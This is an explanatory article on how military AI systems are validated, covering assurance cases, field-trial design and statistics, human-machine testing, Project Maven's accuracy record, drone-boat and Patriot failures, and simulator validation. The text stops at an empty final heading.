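# How military AI is validated: field trials, simulation and expert review

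## What it means to validate a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in sensor images, steer uncrewed vehicles and, increasingly, advise staffs and commanders. Before they rely on such a system, they need evidence that it will do its job, and validation is the search for that evidence. It comes mostly from trials with real equipment, computer simulation and expert judgement. How much the evidence can establish depends a good deal on what the system is for.

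A target recogniser on a small drone takes frames from the drone's camera and marks every vehicle it classes as a mobile missile launcher. Testing it is simple in outline. Testers park some launchers and lorries in a field, fly the drone over them, and count the right and wrong marks. The trial may be expensive, and the field may look nothing like a war zone, but the testers can check each mark because they know which vehicles stood where.

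The other is an escalation adviser for a government's crisis staff. It takes in intelligence reports, troop movements and public statements, and estimates the probability that a rival state will escalate the crisis in the next two weeks. Suppose it gives 30 percent and the rival does not escalate. The staff should expect that outcome seven times in ten if 30 percent was right, and even more often if the true figure was 5 percent. It is hard to say, even in outline, what would show that the adviser works.

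### Built as specified, or fit for use

Verification means checking that a system matches its specification. Validation means checking that a system, or a simulation, is good enough for a stated intended use in the real world. Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation may be used for a stated purpose. For example, it may allow testers to use a model of an infrared camera to judge how a recogniser performs at night.

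A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the contract for the drone recogniser sets a test on 1,000 daylight photographs, 100 of launchers and 900 of other vehicles. To pass, the software must find at least 90 of the launchers and raise no more than 30 false alarms, and it does. Then a unit flies the drone in winter, over launchers parked under netting among grain lorries, and the software misses half of them. The software met its specification, but the specification did not cover winter conditions.

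The same thing can happen even if every vehicle looks as it did in the photographs. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the U.S. Department of Defense's rules for the operational testing of AI, defines three common measures in its glossary. Accuracy is the percentage of classifications that are correct. In the contract test, the software found 90 launchers and left 870 other vehicles unmarked, so its accuracy was 96 percent. Precision is the share of marks that are right, here 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of real launchers that the software finds, here 90 percent.

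If the same software, with the same error rates, is used over a road where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it marks 9 of the launchers and 33 of the other 990 vehicles. Recall is still 90 percent, and accuracy rises slightly, to just under 97 percent. But precision falls to 9 in 42, or 21 percent, which means that roughly four marks in five are wrong.

Whether 33 false marks per thousand vehicles are acceptable in exchange for finding 9 launchers depends on what happens after a mark. They may be if an analyst takes a second look at each marked frame, but they plainly aren't if the mark releases a munition. Calling a recogniser "validated" therefore means little without specifying the use, including its terrain, season, operators and consequences. Someone who moves the software to another use has to check again whether it is good enough. The same applies to the escalation adviser,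 whose estimate may be good enough to prompt an extra intelligence review but nowhere near good enough to justify calling up reserves.

### Ground truth and the assurance case

To score an output, testers need ground truth, which is the correct answer or the actual outcome. For the recogniser on a test range, this is the range staff's record of where each vehicle stood. For footage from a real front, it is often an analyst's label, which may be wrong. For the adviser, it is what the rival went on to do, and testers must decide in advance what counts as escalation, such as whether to include a partial mobilisation or a cyberattack that nobody admits to.

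Test scores alone are not a reason to trust a system in the field. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) use an assurance case to set out what else is needed. An assurance case has three parts. The claims are the conditions that must hold for the system to be acceptable in its intended use. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning by which evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system as fielded.

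For the drone, a claim might be that the recogniser finds nine in ten launchers in open country, in daylight, from below 500 metres. The evidence would be the logs of the trial flights. The argument would need to include reasons to think that the launchers, weather and operators in the trial resemble those in the war.

Claims without evidence give no basis for confidence, and testing that isn't tied to a claim produces paperwork that doesn't help anyone judge the system. Richard and colleagues worry most about a case that has claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them, because it looks like assurance. The recogniser that failed in winter was such a case, since it had a claim and photographs as evidence, but no one had asked whether photographs taken in July could show how it would perform in January.

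Testing, evaluation and the decision to field are separate steps. Testing generates data, and evaluation compares the data with stated criteria. The authority that decides whether to field the system is usually outside the test organisation, and it weighs the evaluation along with operational need, cost and schedule. An army short of drones may reasonably accept the risk of fielding a mediocre recogniser, but that decision doesn't improve the recogniser.

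### An outcome, a modelled outcome, or an opinion

A field trial is a live test with real equipment in a physical setting. Testers compare the system's output with what was actually there. If a launcher was behind a barn, for example, they check whether the software marked it. This direct comparison is the main appeal of field trials, but the results may not carry over to war because a trial covers only the places, seasons and methods of concealment that its organizers arranged.

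In a simulation, testers compare the system's output with a modelled outcome. If a programmer places 50 launchers in a computer-generated landscape, testers know exactly where each one is, and they can run the software over the same valley ten thousand times in rain, smoke or dusk. But the landscape may differ from a real one in ways that affect the software, so the simulation needs validating too. The escalation adviser is harder to test this way because a simulated rival escalates according to rules its designer wrote. An adviser that predicts the simulated rival well has matched the designer's theory of that state, which may be wrong.

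In expert review, people with relevant knowledge judge a system or its outputs without an outcome to compare them against. The weakest form is face validation, in which they say whether a model's behaviour looks right. Imagery analysts could review the recogniser's marks this way, though there is little need where a range record exists. For the adviser, a panel of former diplomats and regional specialists might read its estimates and say whether they seem sensible. The panel's verdict would also be an opinion. It could expose crude mistakes, such as confusing an annual exercise with a mobilisation, but it couldn't show that an estimate of 30 percent was right.

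### Levels of war and kinds of system

Military writers sort decisions by level. The tactical level covers single engagements and small units, and the drone recogniser belongs there. The strategic level covers a whole war or crisis, where the escalation adviser sits. Between them lies the operational level, the running of a campaign made up of many engagements. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir, is an example of AI at this level. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, a campaign that lasted 38 days. (The word "operational" has a second meaning in this field. An operational test is a test under realistic conditions of use, and a system at any level can undergo one.)

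Systems also differ in what they do with their inputs. A perception system, like the recogniser, turns sensor data into labels, which testers can score one by one. An autonomous vehicle acts on what it senses. The Department of Defense manual defines autonomous systems by their authority to make decisions without human intervention. Testers have to judge whole sequences of these systems' behaviour, including what a vehicle does when it loses its radio link halfway home. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a human then makes. Examples include the escalation adviser and Agent Network, which the US department launched in June 2026. Richard and colleagues write that Agent Network will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

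With decision support, the combined performance of the human and the software is what matters, because the staff may ignore a good recommendation or catch a bad one before it does much harm. Decision-support systems exist at every level, including tactical software that suggests which battery should fire, but at the strategic level nearly every system is decision support.

### Who tests in the United States

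American practice divides testing into developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests take place while a system is still being built, to find and fix faults. Operational tests put the finished system in the hands of ordinary military users in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, describes developmental testing as a check on technical specifications and contract terms, and operational testing as a measure of whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system. Developmental testing therefore corresponds roughly to verification and operational testing to validation. Traditionally, an aircraft that failed its operational test went back to developmental testing. The National Academies committee thought the two stages cannot be separated so cleanly for AI,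 because developers keep retraining a model after it enters service.

Contractors and the government share developmental testing, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The government is responsible for operational testing, which is done mainly by test organisations within the services, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office that Congress created in 1983, oversees their work. The office approves the operational test plans of major programmes, monitors the testing and reports on it separately from the services, but it does not run most tests itself. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the office's capacity for this oversight.

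The U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions (govinfo, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*). An assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not qualify. The Code also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test of a major programme, unless they would also operate or support the system in combat.

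### The 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems

DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, applies these ideas to AI. Its most concrete requirements concern data. Developers train a model on one dataset and tune it on another, which the manual calls the "validation" dataset, as computer scientists do. This use of the word is unrelated to validation in the sense of fitness for use. Developers and testers share a third dataset for testing. Testers withhold a fourth, the independent test dataset, from the developers, and it has no items in common with the others. It must be representative of operations and include examples unlike the training data. For the drone recogniser, it would include pictures of launchers in snow and under netting that the developers had never seen.

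Testers must also examine the model inside the whole system and with its users. A recogniser that runs well on a laboratory computer may perform worse once engineers compress it to fit the drone's processor, and under the manual testers consider that effect. They must also assess how far users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether users notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with a model's training or test data. Any simulation that testers use to complement live data must go through verification, validation and accreditation. After fielding, the programme manager sets criteria that trigger new tests, and test organisations support monitoring that can detect when incoming data drift away from the data the model has previously processed.

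The manual was still in force in July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes an entry dated 10 July 2026 and shows the manual under its original date, with no change or cancellation. It is less certain how strictly the manual binds, because a board set up in January 2026 may waive testing requirements that do not come from statute, according to War on the Rocks.

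The manual's larger limitation is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Even so, it lists hallucinations among the problems that test plans must account for. The manual covers the drone recogniser, but not an escalation adviser built on a large language model or the language model in the Maven example. The general rules on operational testing, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), still cover both language-model systems if the department buys them through its acquisition system. Those rules call for trained operators, representative conditions and realistic threats, but give no procedure for testing a language model. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes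 how the department asked industry in March 2026 for proposals to fill part of this gap, with software and government-defined benchmarks for testing new AI models, including AI agents and teams of humans and machines.

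## Field trials and evidence from combat

An operational test of the drone recogniser is designed around the decision it has to inform. Suppose an army wants to issue the drone to reconnaissance platoons, which will pass the positions of launchers to an artillery battery. The test has to establish whether an ordinary platoon, using the drone in the places and seasons where the army expects to fight, can find launchers quickly enough and with few enough false reports for the battery to act on the platoon's reports. The test requires people, vehicles and a good deal of land.

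### Setting up the trial

Testers first define a single trial, which here is one flight past one site that may hold a launcher, a decoy, some lorries or nothing. The crew either reports a launcher within ten minutes or does not. From these reports testers calculate recall and precision, as in the contract test on photographs, but for the crew and the drone together. They also time each report and measure the error in its position. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 manual, they would also count how often the system did something that was not its task. These extra measures are useful because, as the think tank CNAS (2025) points out, technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A recogniser may label nearly every frame correctly and still be of little use if its mark reaches the battery after the launcher has driven off.

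The testers might then vary the light (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, snow), terrain (open, wooded, built-up), concealment (none, netting, decoys nearby) and jamming of the drone's radio link (off, on). There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 combinations of these settings, and few armies would pay to fly them all. A well-chosen set of 18 can include every pair of settings at least once, such as snow with netting or dusk with jamming. This is a simple form of combinatorial testing, which the manual lists among its methods. It can miss a fault that appears only when three settings coincide, so if the army expects to face launchers under netting, in snow, at dusk, the testers should add that case.

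The crews should come from ordinary platoons and get the same training hours and instructions that other platoons will get. Company engineers would probably do better, but the army won't send them to war.

Another unit plays the enemy. Its soldiers hide the launchers, build decoys from timber and tarpaulin, and switch the jammers on and off. They should be free to change their methods as they learn what fools the software, because a trial that follows a script the developer has read measures little beyond performance against that script. The crews must not know which sites hold launchers. Some sites should be empty, since a crew that expects a launcher at every stop will tend to report one.

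Range staff log the true position of every vehicle. Before the first flight, the testers write down how close a reported position must be to the true one to count as a find, and which flights they will exclude. The exclusion rule is easy to abuse. If the drone crashes in heavy rain, the developer may ask for a "no test" because the recogniser had no chance to work, but the drone would still have found nothing for a platoon relying on it.

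Suppose the crews fly past launchers 60 times and find them 51 times, or 85 percent. They find 29 of 30 in daylight on open ground, but only 22 of 30, or 73 percent, at dusk under netting. A commander who plans to move at dusk against an enemy that uses netting should work from the 73 percent figure, so the testers should report the results for each condition as well as the average.

### The operator as part of the system

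In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should treat the people who use an AI system as one of its components. They give the example of a system whose algorithm is 95 percent reliable but whose users struggle to fill its gaps. It may perform worse in practice than a system with a 90 percent reliable algorithm and a more effective human-machine team.

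As a hypothetical example, suppose operators catch one in ten of the errors made by the 95 percent system and seven in ten of those made by the 90 percent system. The combined results are 95.5 percent and 97 percent. But people also overrule software when it is right. If operators of the 90 percent system reject one in twenty of its correct answers, its combined result falls to 92.5 percent. Helmer and colleagues complain that many programmes do not effectively test their assumption that a human will correct machine errors, and often leave out cases where a human overrules a correct machine choice.

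An uplift study measures what the AI adds by comparing how well people do the same task with and without it. To test the recogniser, analysts might be asked to search drone footage for launchers, half of them with the software's marks on screen and half with their usual viewing tools. Testers assign the analysts at random so that the best ones don't all end up in one group.

Finding enough analysts is hard. Helmer and colleagues estimate that testers might get tens of participants at best for most systems, while tests of the AI itself typically rely on massive numbers of runs. Suppose 12 analysts work with the software and 12 without it, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval around the difference between the groups is then about 13 points either way, so the test could easily miss a real gain of 10 points. Testers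 can narrow the interval by having all 24 analysts work both with and without the software, on different footage. If the analysts' individual gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either way. Half should begin with the software and half without it, because everyone improves with practice.

Testers could use the same design to find out whether the escalation adviser changes analysts' minds, but they would need outcomes to score to tell whether it changes them for the better. The US Air Force faced a similar difficulty in its planning experiments, in which officers and software worked on the same problems, and relied on experts to judge the plans.

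Perhaps the best-known claim about the benefits of military AI comes from a series of exercises rather than a controlled study. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in its 2023–2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Georgetown University's CSET cites the same comparison.

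A saving on that scale is hard to explain away entirely, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war fought two decades earlier, and it measures a cell's output rather than the share of its targets that were correct. It also combines the effect of the AI with that of a lot of ordinary software. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted by CSIS, recalled that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Putting everything on one screen would have saved a lot of labour even if humans still made every detection.

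### How many trials are enough

Suppose the army wants 95 percent confidence that the crew and drone succeed more than 95 percent of the time. The testers need a run of successes so long that a system at or below that threshold would produce it no more than 5 percent of the time. A system with a success rate of *p* has a *pⁿ* chance of succeeding *n* times in a row, so they need *pⁿ* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*. With *p* at 0.95, they need 59 straight successes, which would happen 4.8 percent of the time, because 58 would still happen 5.1 percent of the time.

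The number of trials needed rises steeply as the failure rate the army will accept falls. As a rule of thumb, it is three divided by that rate.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost at $244 million a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 59 | $14.4 billion |
| Above 99% | 299 | $73.0 billion |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | $730.8 billion |

The cost column uses one of the most expensive kinds of live test. The US Missile Defense Agency said its intercept test of 30 May 2017 cost $244 million. In that test, an interceptor launched from California destroyed a mock intercontinental missile fired from the Marshall Islands. The agency has run only about twenty intercept tests of this system since 1999, too few to establish its reliability by repetition alone. Drone flights are far cheaper. If each one cost $5,000 for the crew, the range and the opposing unit, 2,995 flights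 would cost about $15 million, which a large programme could afford.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A recogniser with a true success rate of 97 percent meets the 95 percent standard, but it has only a 17 percent chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. Even at a true rate of 99 percent, the chance is only 55 percent. Testers can allow one failure and still support the same claim if they run 93 trials, or two failures if they run 124.

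The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent, which field trials often are not. Suppose the drone films each of 20 parked launchers 50 times, for a total of 1,000 looks. If the software misses a launcher once because of an odd shadow, it will probably miss it again on the next pass. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of looks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of looks at each object and *r* is the correlation between those looks. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 looks are equivalent to about 39 independent ones, too few for even the 95 percent claim.

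Testing under varied conditions raises the total further. Fifty-nine successes spread over mixed weather support a claim about that mixture. To make the same claim separately for each of the 18 chosen combinations of conditions, the testers need 1,062 successful flights, and for all 162 they need 9,558. They need fewer flights if they use a statistical model that pools results across conditions, but they must then assume, for instance, that rain hurts performance about as much in woodland as in a town.

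If the developer releases a new software version every quarter and none of the old results carry over, repeating the 1,062 flights for each version would take 4,248 flights a year. Some results usually do carry over, though how many depends on what changed. Old results may not carry over even when the developer retrains the model on identical data, because, according to the Department of Defense manual, several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models.

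The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that testers with limited budgets start with large batches of cheap tests on isolated components, such as a target detector and its camera. These tests show the conditions in which the software nearly always works and those in which it nearly always fails. Live trials in those conditions would produce little new evidence, so the testers save their expensive flights for the uncertain cases in between.

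The advice is sensible, but it depends on the cheap tests correctly identifying which conditions are easy. Testing hard cases also doesn't give the success rate in ordinary use. If crews find 60 percent of launchers in hard conditions and 98 percent in the rest, and hard conditions make up a fifth of expected missions, the overall rate is about 90 percent. Testers need to know the mix of missions to calculate that. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so its advice was not written for systems like the escalation adviser.

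### Project Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. It is one of the few military recognition programmes with public accuracy figures, but most of the figures are old and they are inconsistent with each other.

In Project Maven's earliest combat trials, on footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy after a week, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits Defense One. The journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project gives a much less favourable account. In a review of her book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) relates that special operators in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it. Even after a contractor had helped them get some value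 from it, more than half of its detections were wrong.

Both figures could be correct. As in the launcher example, a system can have high accuracy but poor precision when targets are rare. "About 80 percent accurate" may describe all the objects in a set of clips, while "more than half wrong" may describe only the marks an operator had to deal with. Reconciling the figures would require knowing how many objects each one covers, how common targets were, and who decided what the right answers were.

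In Somalia, the way the software marked objects caused problems in addition to its errors. Manson explained in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software processed each video frame separately. It could detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next, so the marks flickered and distracted the people watching. It also marked everything it could. The team had to work out whether to mark objects with a box or a solid blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. Testers who scored the algorithm on still images in a laboratory would have had no reason to notice these problems.

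In February 2024 Manson reported the most useful comparison with humans in Bloomberg. By the 18th Airborne Corps's own figures, its people identified a tank correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. The corps was championing Maven and had no obvious motive to make it look worse than its soldiers, which makes the figures more believable, though a news summary is weaker evidence than a test report. The drone recogniser had the same kind of failure in winter.

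Manson also reported that an operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. At that rate, the operator has 45 seconds per target to catch a wrong mark instead of two minutes, and at 60 percent accuracy many marks would be wrong.

These percentages describe models that Maven's engineers have had years to replace. CSIS writes that, by all accounts, the system's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023–2024. In its explainer, CSIS puts the number of current users at roughly 80,000 and gives estimates of how much Maven speeds up targeting, but no current error rate. Neither the old percentages nor the figures on users and speed show how well Maven recognises a tank today.

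### The drone-boat trials of 2025

An uncrewed boat's failures can be easier to spot than a recogniser's, because people nearby can see when the boat stops. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the previous month. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and fell back into the water. The boats came from different companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Reuters also reported that, some weeks before the test, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the sea. A person with knowledge of the incidents blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software.

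The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen uncrewed boats had stopped in the water during another Navy test off California that May. The boats were using software from Anduril, a US defence company. Sailors warned afterwards of safety violations and possible loss of life. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development, that its engineers were making progress, and that the failures did not indicate fundamental flaws in its technology.

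Anduril's point about developmental tests is fair, since a programme that never fails one is probably running easy tests. But its reply can't show that the fault is gone. That would require repeating the exercise with the corrected software, ideally with the same number of boats, and with sailors rather than company staff at the controls.

The failures are also hard to count. If one error in shared software stopped a dozen boats, the Navy saw only one fault. That may be worse for a planner than twelve separate breakdowns, because a shared fault can stop many boats at once. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the risk that subsystems that appear to perform well separately will prove ineffective or inconsistent when integrated, and the Reuters account fits that description. Testing each boat alone, or the control software alone, might have missed the problem.

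### What combat adds and leaves out

Even a good field trial lacks a real enemy. In combat, opponents invent decoys that the testers didn't think of, and crews are tired and frightened. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), written by an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, argues that the department learns a great deal about a system after formal testing ends, so it should extend testing into training and operations. The war in Ukraine was this sort of test for Maven. According to Kraus's account of Manson's book, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help it pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in one day. Manson told Hendrix that the war tested Maven thoroughly and that the system still wasn't good enough, though the war helped its supporters in the Pentagon argue for it.

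But war is a poor experiment because commanders don't withhold a system from randomly chosen units to create a control group. If strikes succeed more often in sectors that use the AI, the reason may be that those sectors have better drones or face a weaker enemy.

Missed targets in combat also tend to go unrecorded. During one live raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human analysts had seen. This is good evidence that the software could sometimes detect what people missed, but it doesn't show how often, because if the software and the analysts had both missed someone else, probably no one would ever have known. On a test range, staff have a list of the parked launchers and can identify a miss at once. Without such a list, recall is close to impossible to calculate.

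Even a hit may be hard to confirm. Smoke and collapsed roofs hide what a building held, and a burning vehicle may have been a decoy. The US Army spent more than a year after the 1991 Gulf War trying to determine whether its Patriot air defence missiles had hit their targets.

### Patriot in 1991 and 2003

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it had engaged. By April 1992 the Army was claiming success in over 70 percent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and over 40 percent in Israel. That September GAO published *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*. The Army had high confidence in its claims for about a quarter of the engagements. In only about 9 percent of engagements did GAO find the strongest kind of evidence that Patriot had destroyed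 a warhead, such as Scud debris containing Patriot fragments.

Nine percent is the share of engagements with strong evidence that Patriot succeeded. It isn't an estimate of Patriot's success rate, because in many of the other engagements nobody could tell either way. Theodore Postol and George Lewis, physicists at MIT, studied news footage of the engagements and concluded that Patriot had destroyed very few warheads, and possibly none. Patriot's defenders, including its manufacturer Raytheon, objected that news video was too slow to show an intercept. The objection had some basis, because two missiles closing on each other at 3 kilometres a second cover 100 metres between frames of ordinary video.

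Part of the dispute was over the word "intercepted". An Army general later explained that it had meant that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths in the sky, but people in a city under attack care whether the warhead explodes. The Scuds added to the problem by breaking up as they fell, which surrounded the warhead with debris that looked like targets. Even after later study, the 1991 record supports the conclusion that the early claims were far too high, but not a precise figure.

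The evidence on missile intercepts from the 2003 invasion of Iraq was clearer. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The result was good, but the sample was small. Even nine successes in nine independent trials would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true success rate was above about 72 percent.

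The same campaign exposed a much rarer kind of failure, in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew, after its software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar also locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar. The task force found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Users of AI will recognise this problem, although Patriot's software did not use machine learning.

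Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000. To show beforehand that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed some 60,000 trials without a failure. The comparison between sorties and trials is rough, since many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. No one could have run that many trials, but the task force noted that the system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had already performed poorly in many training exercises. Those results were a reason for the Army to give the crews more control over firing, even though no test had measured the risk of a shootdown.

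### The 2026 Iran campaign

Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026, produced data on a larger scale than any exercise could. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes, according to Pentagon data that War on the Rocks cites. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day with them. These figures describe the pace of the campaign and the capacity of the software, but they don't include an error rate. A total of 13,000 strikes is consistent with 130 mistaken strikes (1 percent) or 1,300 (10 percent).

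It is unclear how much AI contributed to the pace. Some accounts of the first day say Maven helped generate 1,000 targets, while others say US forces struck 1,000. These counts can differ because forces may not strike every target the system nominates, and may strike targets that analysts found months earlier. Manson, who has documented Maven's role in the campaign more than most, told Hendrix that hitting a thousand targets in 24 hours "doesn't have to be because of AI", though she noted that US Central Command credits AI with speeding up its work.

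Human approval of Maven's suggestions does not show how accurate the software is. If accuracy were measured by how often operators accepted its suggestions, an operator who accepted everything would give it a perfect score. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom CSET quotes, said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. In Manson's book, which Kraus quotes, an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm in a quick rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media also relays Manson's concern that, as the process speeds up, people are losing the ability to cross-check what lies behind each decision.

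Damage assessment raises a similar problem. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven, combined with Claude, can review damage reports after an attack. This may well save analysts time, but if the system that helped choose a target also helps judge the strike, it could repeat an earlier mistake, so that a misidentified warehouse is recorded as a destroyed missile store.

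In the worst reported error of the campaign, a US strike hit a girls' school in Iran and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. Investigators may find the cause of such a disaster, whether it was a bad detection, an out-of-date database or a human decision, but they can't calculate an error rate from a single strike already known to have gone wrong.

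To estimate Maven's precision, the share of its nominations that are correct, the Pentagon would have to draw a random sample of nominations, including those that officers rejected, and have analysts who had not seen Maven's output check them against later imagery and other intelligence. To estimate recall, the share of real targets that Maven finds, the analysts would also have to search a sample of areas where Maven had marked nothing. That work is slow and dull, and it is hard to justify to a commander who wants the same analysts looking for targets.

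## Simulation of sensors, vehicles and weapons

Testing the drone recogniser in every combination of conditions would take thousands of flights. A computer could simulate that many overnight, but testers would need real flights to check whether the simulation is close enough to reality.

### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Military testers classify simulations by which parts are real. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment, and only the weapons' effects are simulated. For example, a platoon in a field trial finds a real launcher, and a computer calculates whether artillery would have hit it. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. A drone crew might sit at its usual console and watch video of a computer-generated valley. In a constructive simulation, software simulates both the people and the equipment. One program flies the drone and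 another hides the launchers, while the tester sets the starting conditions and reads the results.

Constructive simulations can run much faster than real time because no human has to keep up with them. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, a company that develops AI pilots, reports that the company runs millions of simulated dogfights a day in training. Virtual simulations can run only as fast as their crews can work, so testers use them when they need to know how people will react. Many tests mix the types. For instance, a real aircraft can fight an opponent that exists only in its computer.

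Besides saving time, simulation lets testers repeat a near-collision a thousand times without endangering anyone, or study an event as rare as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. It also helps them keep secrets, since an aircraft that uses its jammer over an open range emits signals that a foreign ship or satellite may record. Testers can also simulate threats they can't obtain, such as a rival's newest air-defence batteries.

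### How testers validate a simulator

As with any validation, testers begin by stating the intended use. For the drone, they might want to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, how often ordinary crews find launchers in daylight on open ground and at dusk under netting. They should agree on that tolerance before seeing any results.

Next they collect live data, which they have to compare with the simulator's results condition by condition, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average. In the imagined field trial, crews found 29 of 30 launchers in daylight on open ground and 22 of 30 at dusk under netting. The testers rebuild the same sites in the simulator and have crews search them many times. Suppose the crews find 80 percent of the simulated launchers in daylight and 90 percent at dusk under netting. The simulator and the field trial both average 85 percent over the two conditions,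 but the simulator is badly wrong in each. If its rates were right, live results this far off would occur only about one time in a hundred in each condition. Perhaps the simulated sun dazzles the camera too much and the simulated netting hides too little.

Live and simulated results can also appear to agree because the testers collected too little data to detect a difference. If the crews had made only 10 flights at dusk and found 7 launchers, a simulated rate of 90 percent would have passed a conventional statistical test, because crews with that success rate find 7 or fewer about 7 percent of the time. Flying less would therefore make a simulator easier to validate. To avoid this, testers can require enough flights to rule out a difference larger than the tolerance. At a success rate of 90 percent, that takes about 35 live flights in each condition, even when the live and simulated rates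 match exactly.

Intermediate results from simulation and field trials, such as the distance at which the software first marks a launcher, need to be compared as well as the success rate. A simulator can produce the right success rate by accident if its camera is too sharp and its launchers are too well hidden, because the two errors can offset each other.

Finally, the testers record the conditions in which the simulator stayed within the tolerance, and an accrediting official approves it for those conditions. After some repairs to the simulator, the accreditation might cover daylight on open ground but still exclude netting.

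Different organisations test the same system with different simulators. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers represent a system and its surroundings with different levels of accuracy, or fidelity, and have trouble combining what they learn. CNAS recommended that the Department of Defense give contractors and testers common, validated simulation tools so that they don't each build their own.

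### Between the tested points and beyond them

Suppose the live flights took place at heights of 300 and 500 metres, and the simulator matched the results at both. Using it to estimate performance at 400 metres is interpolation, because that height lies between the tested ones, while using it for 1,500 metres is extrapolation. Interpolation is usually safer, though it can fail if something changes abruptly between the tested heights, such as a launcher becoming too small in the picture for the software to recognise.

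Evaluators can easily extrapolate beyond the tested conditions without noticing. For example, a simulator may have matched live flights in snow by day and on dry ground at dusk, though nobody has checked it for snow at dusk.

Some extrapolations have better support than others. Testers can use optics to calculate with confidence how many pixels a launcher fills at 1,500 metres, but they have no comparable theory of how a neural network will respond to those pixels.

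Armies want simulators largely for conditions they can't create on a range, and in those conditions they have to extrapolate.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

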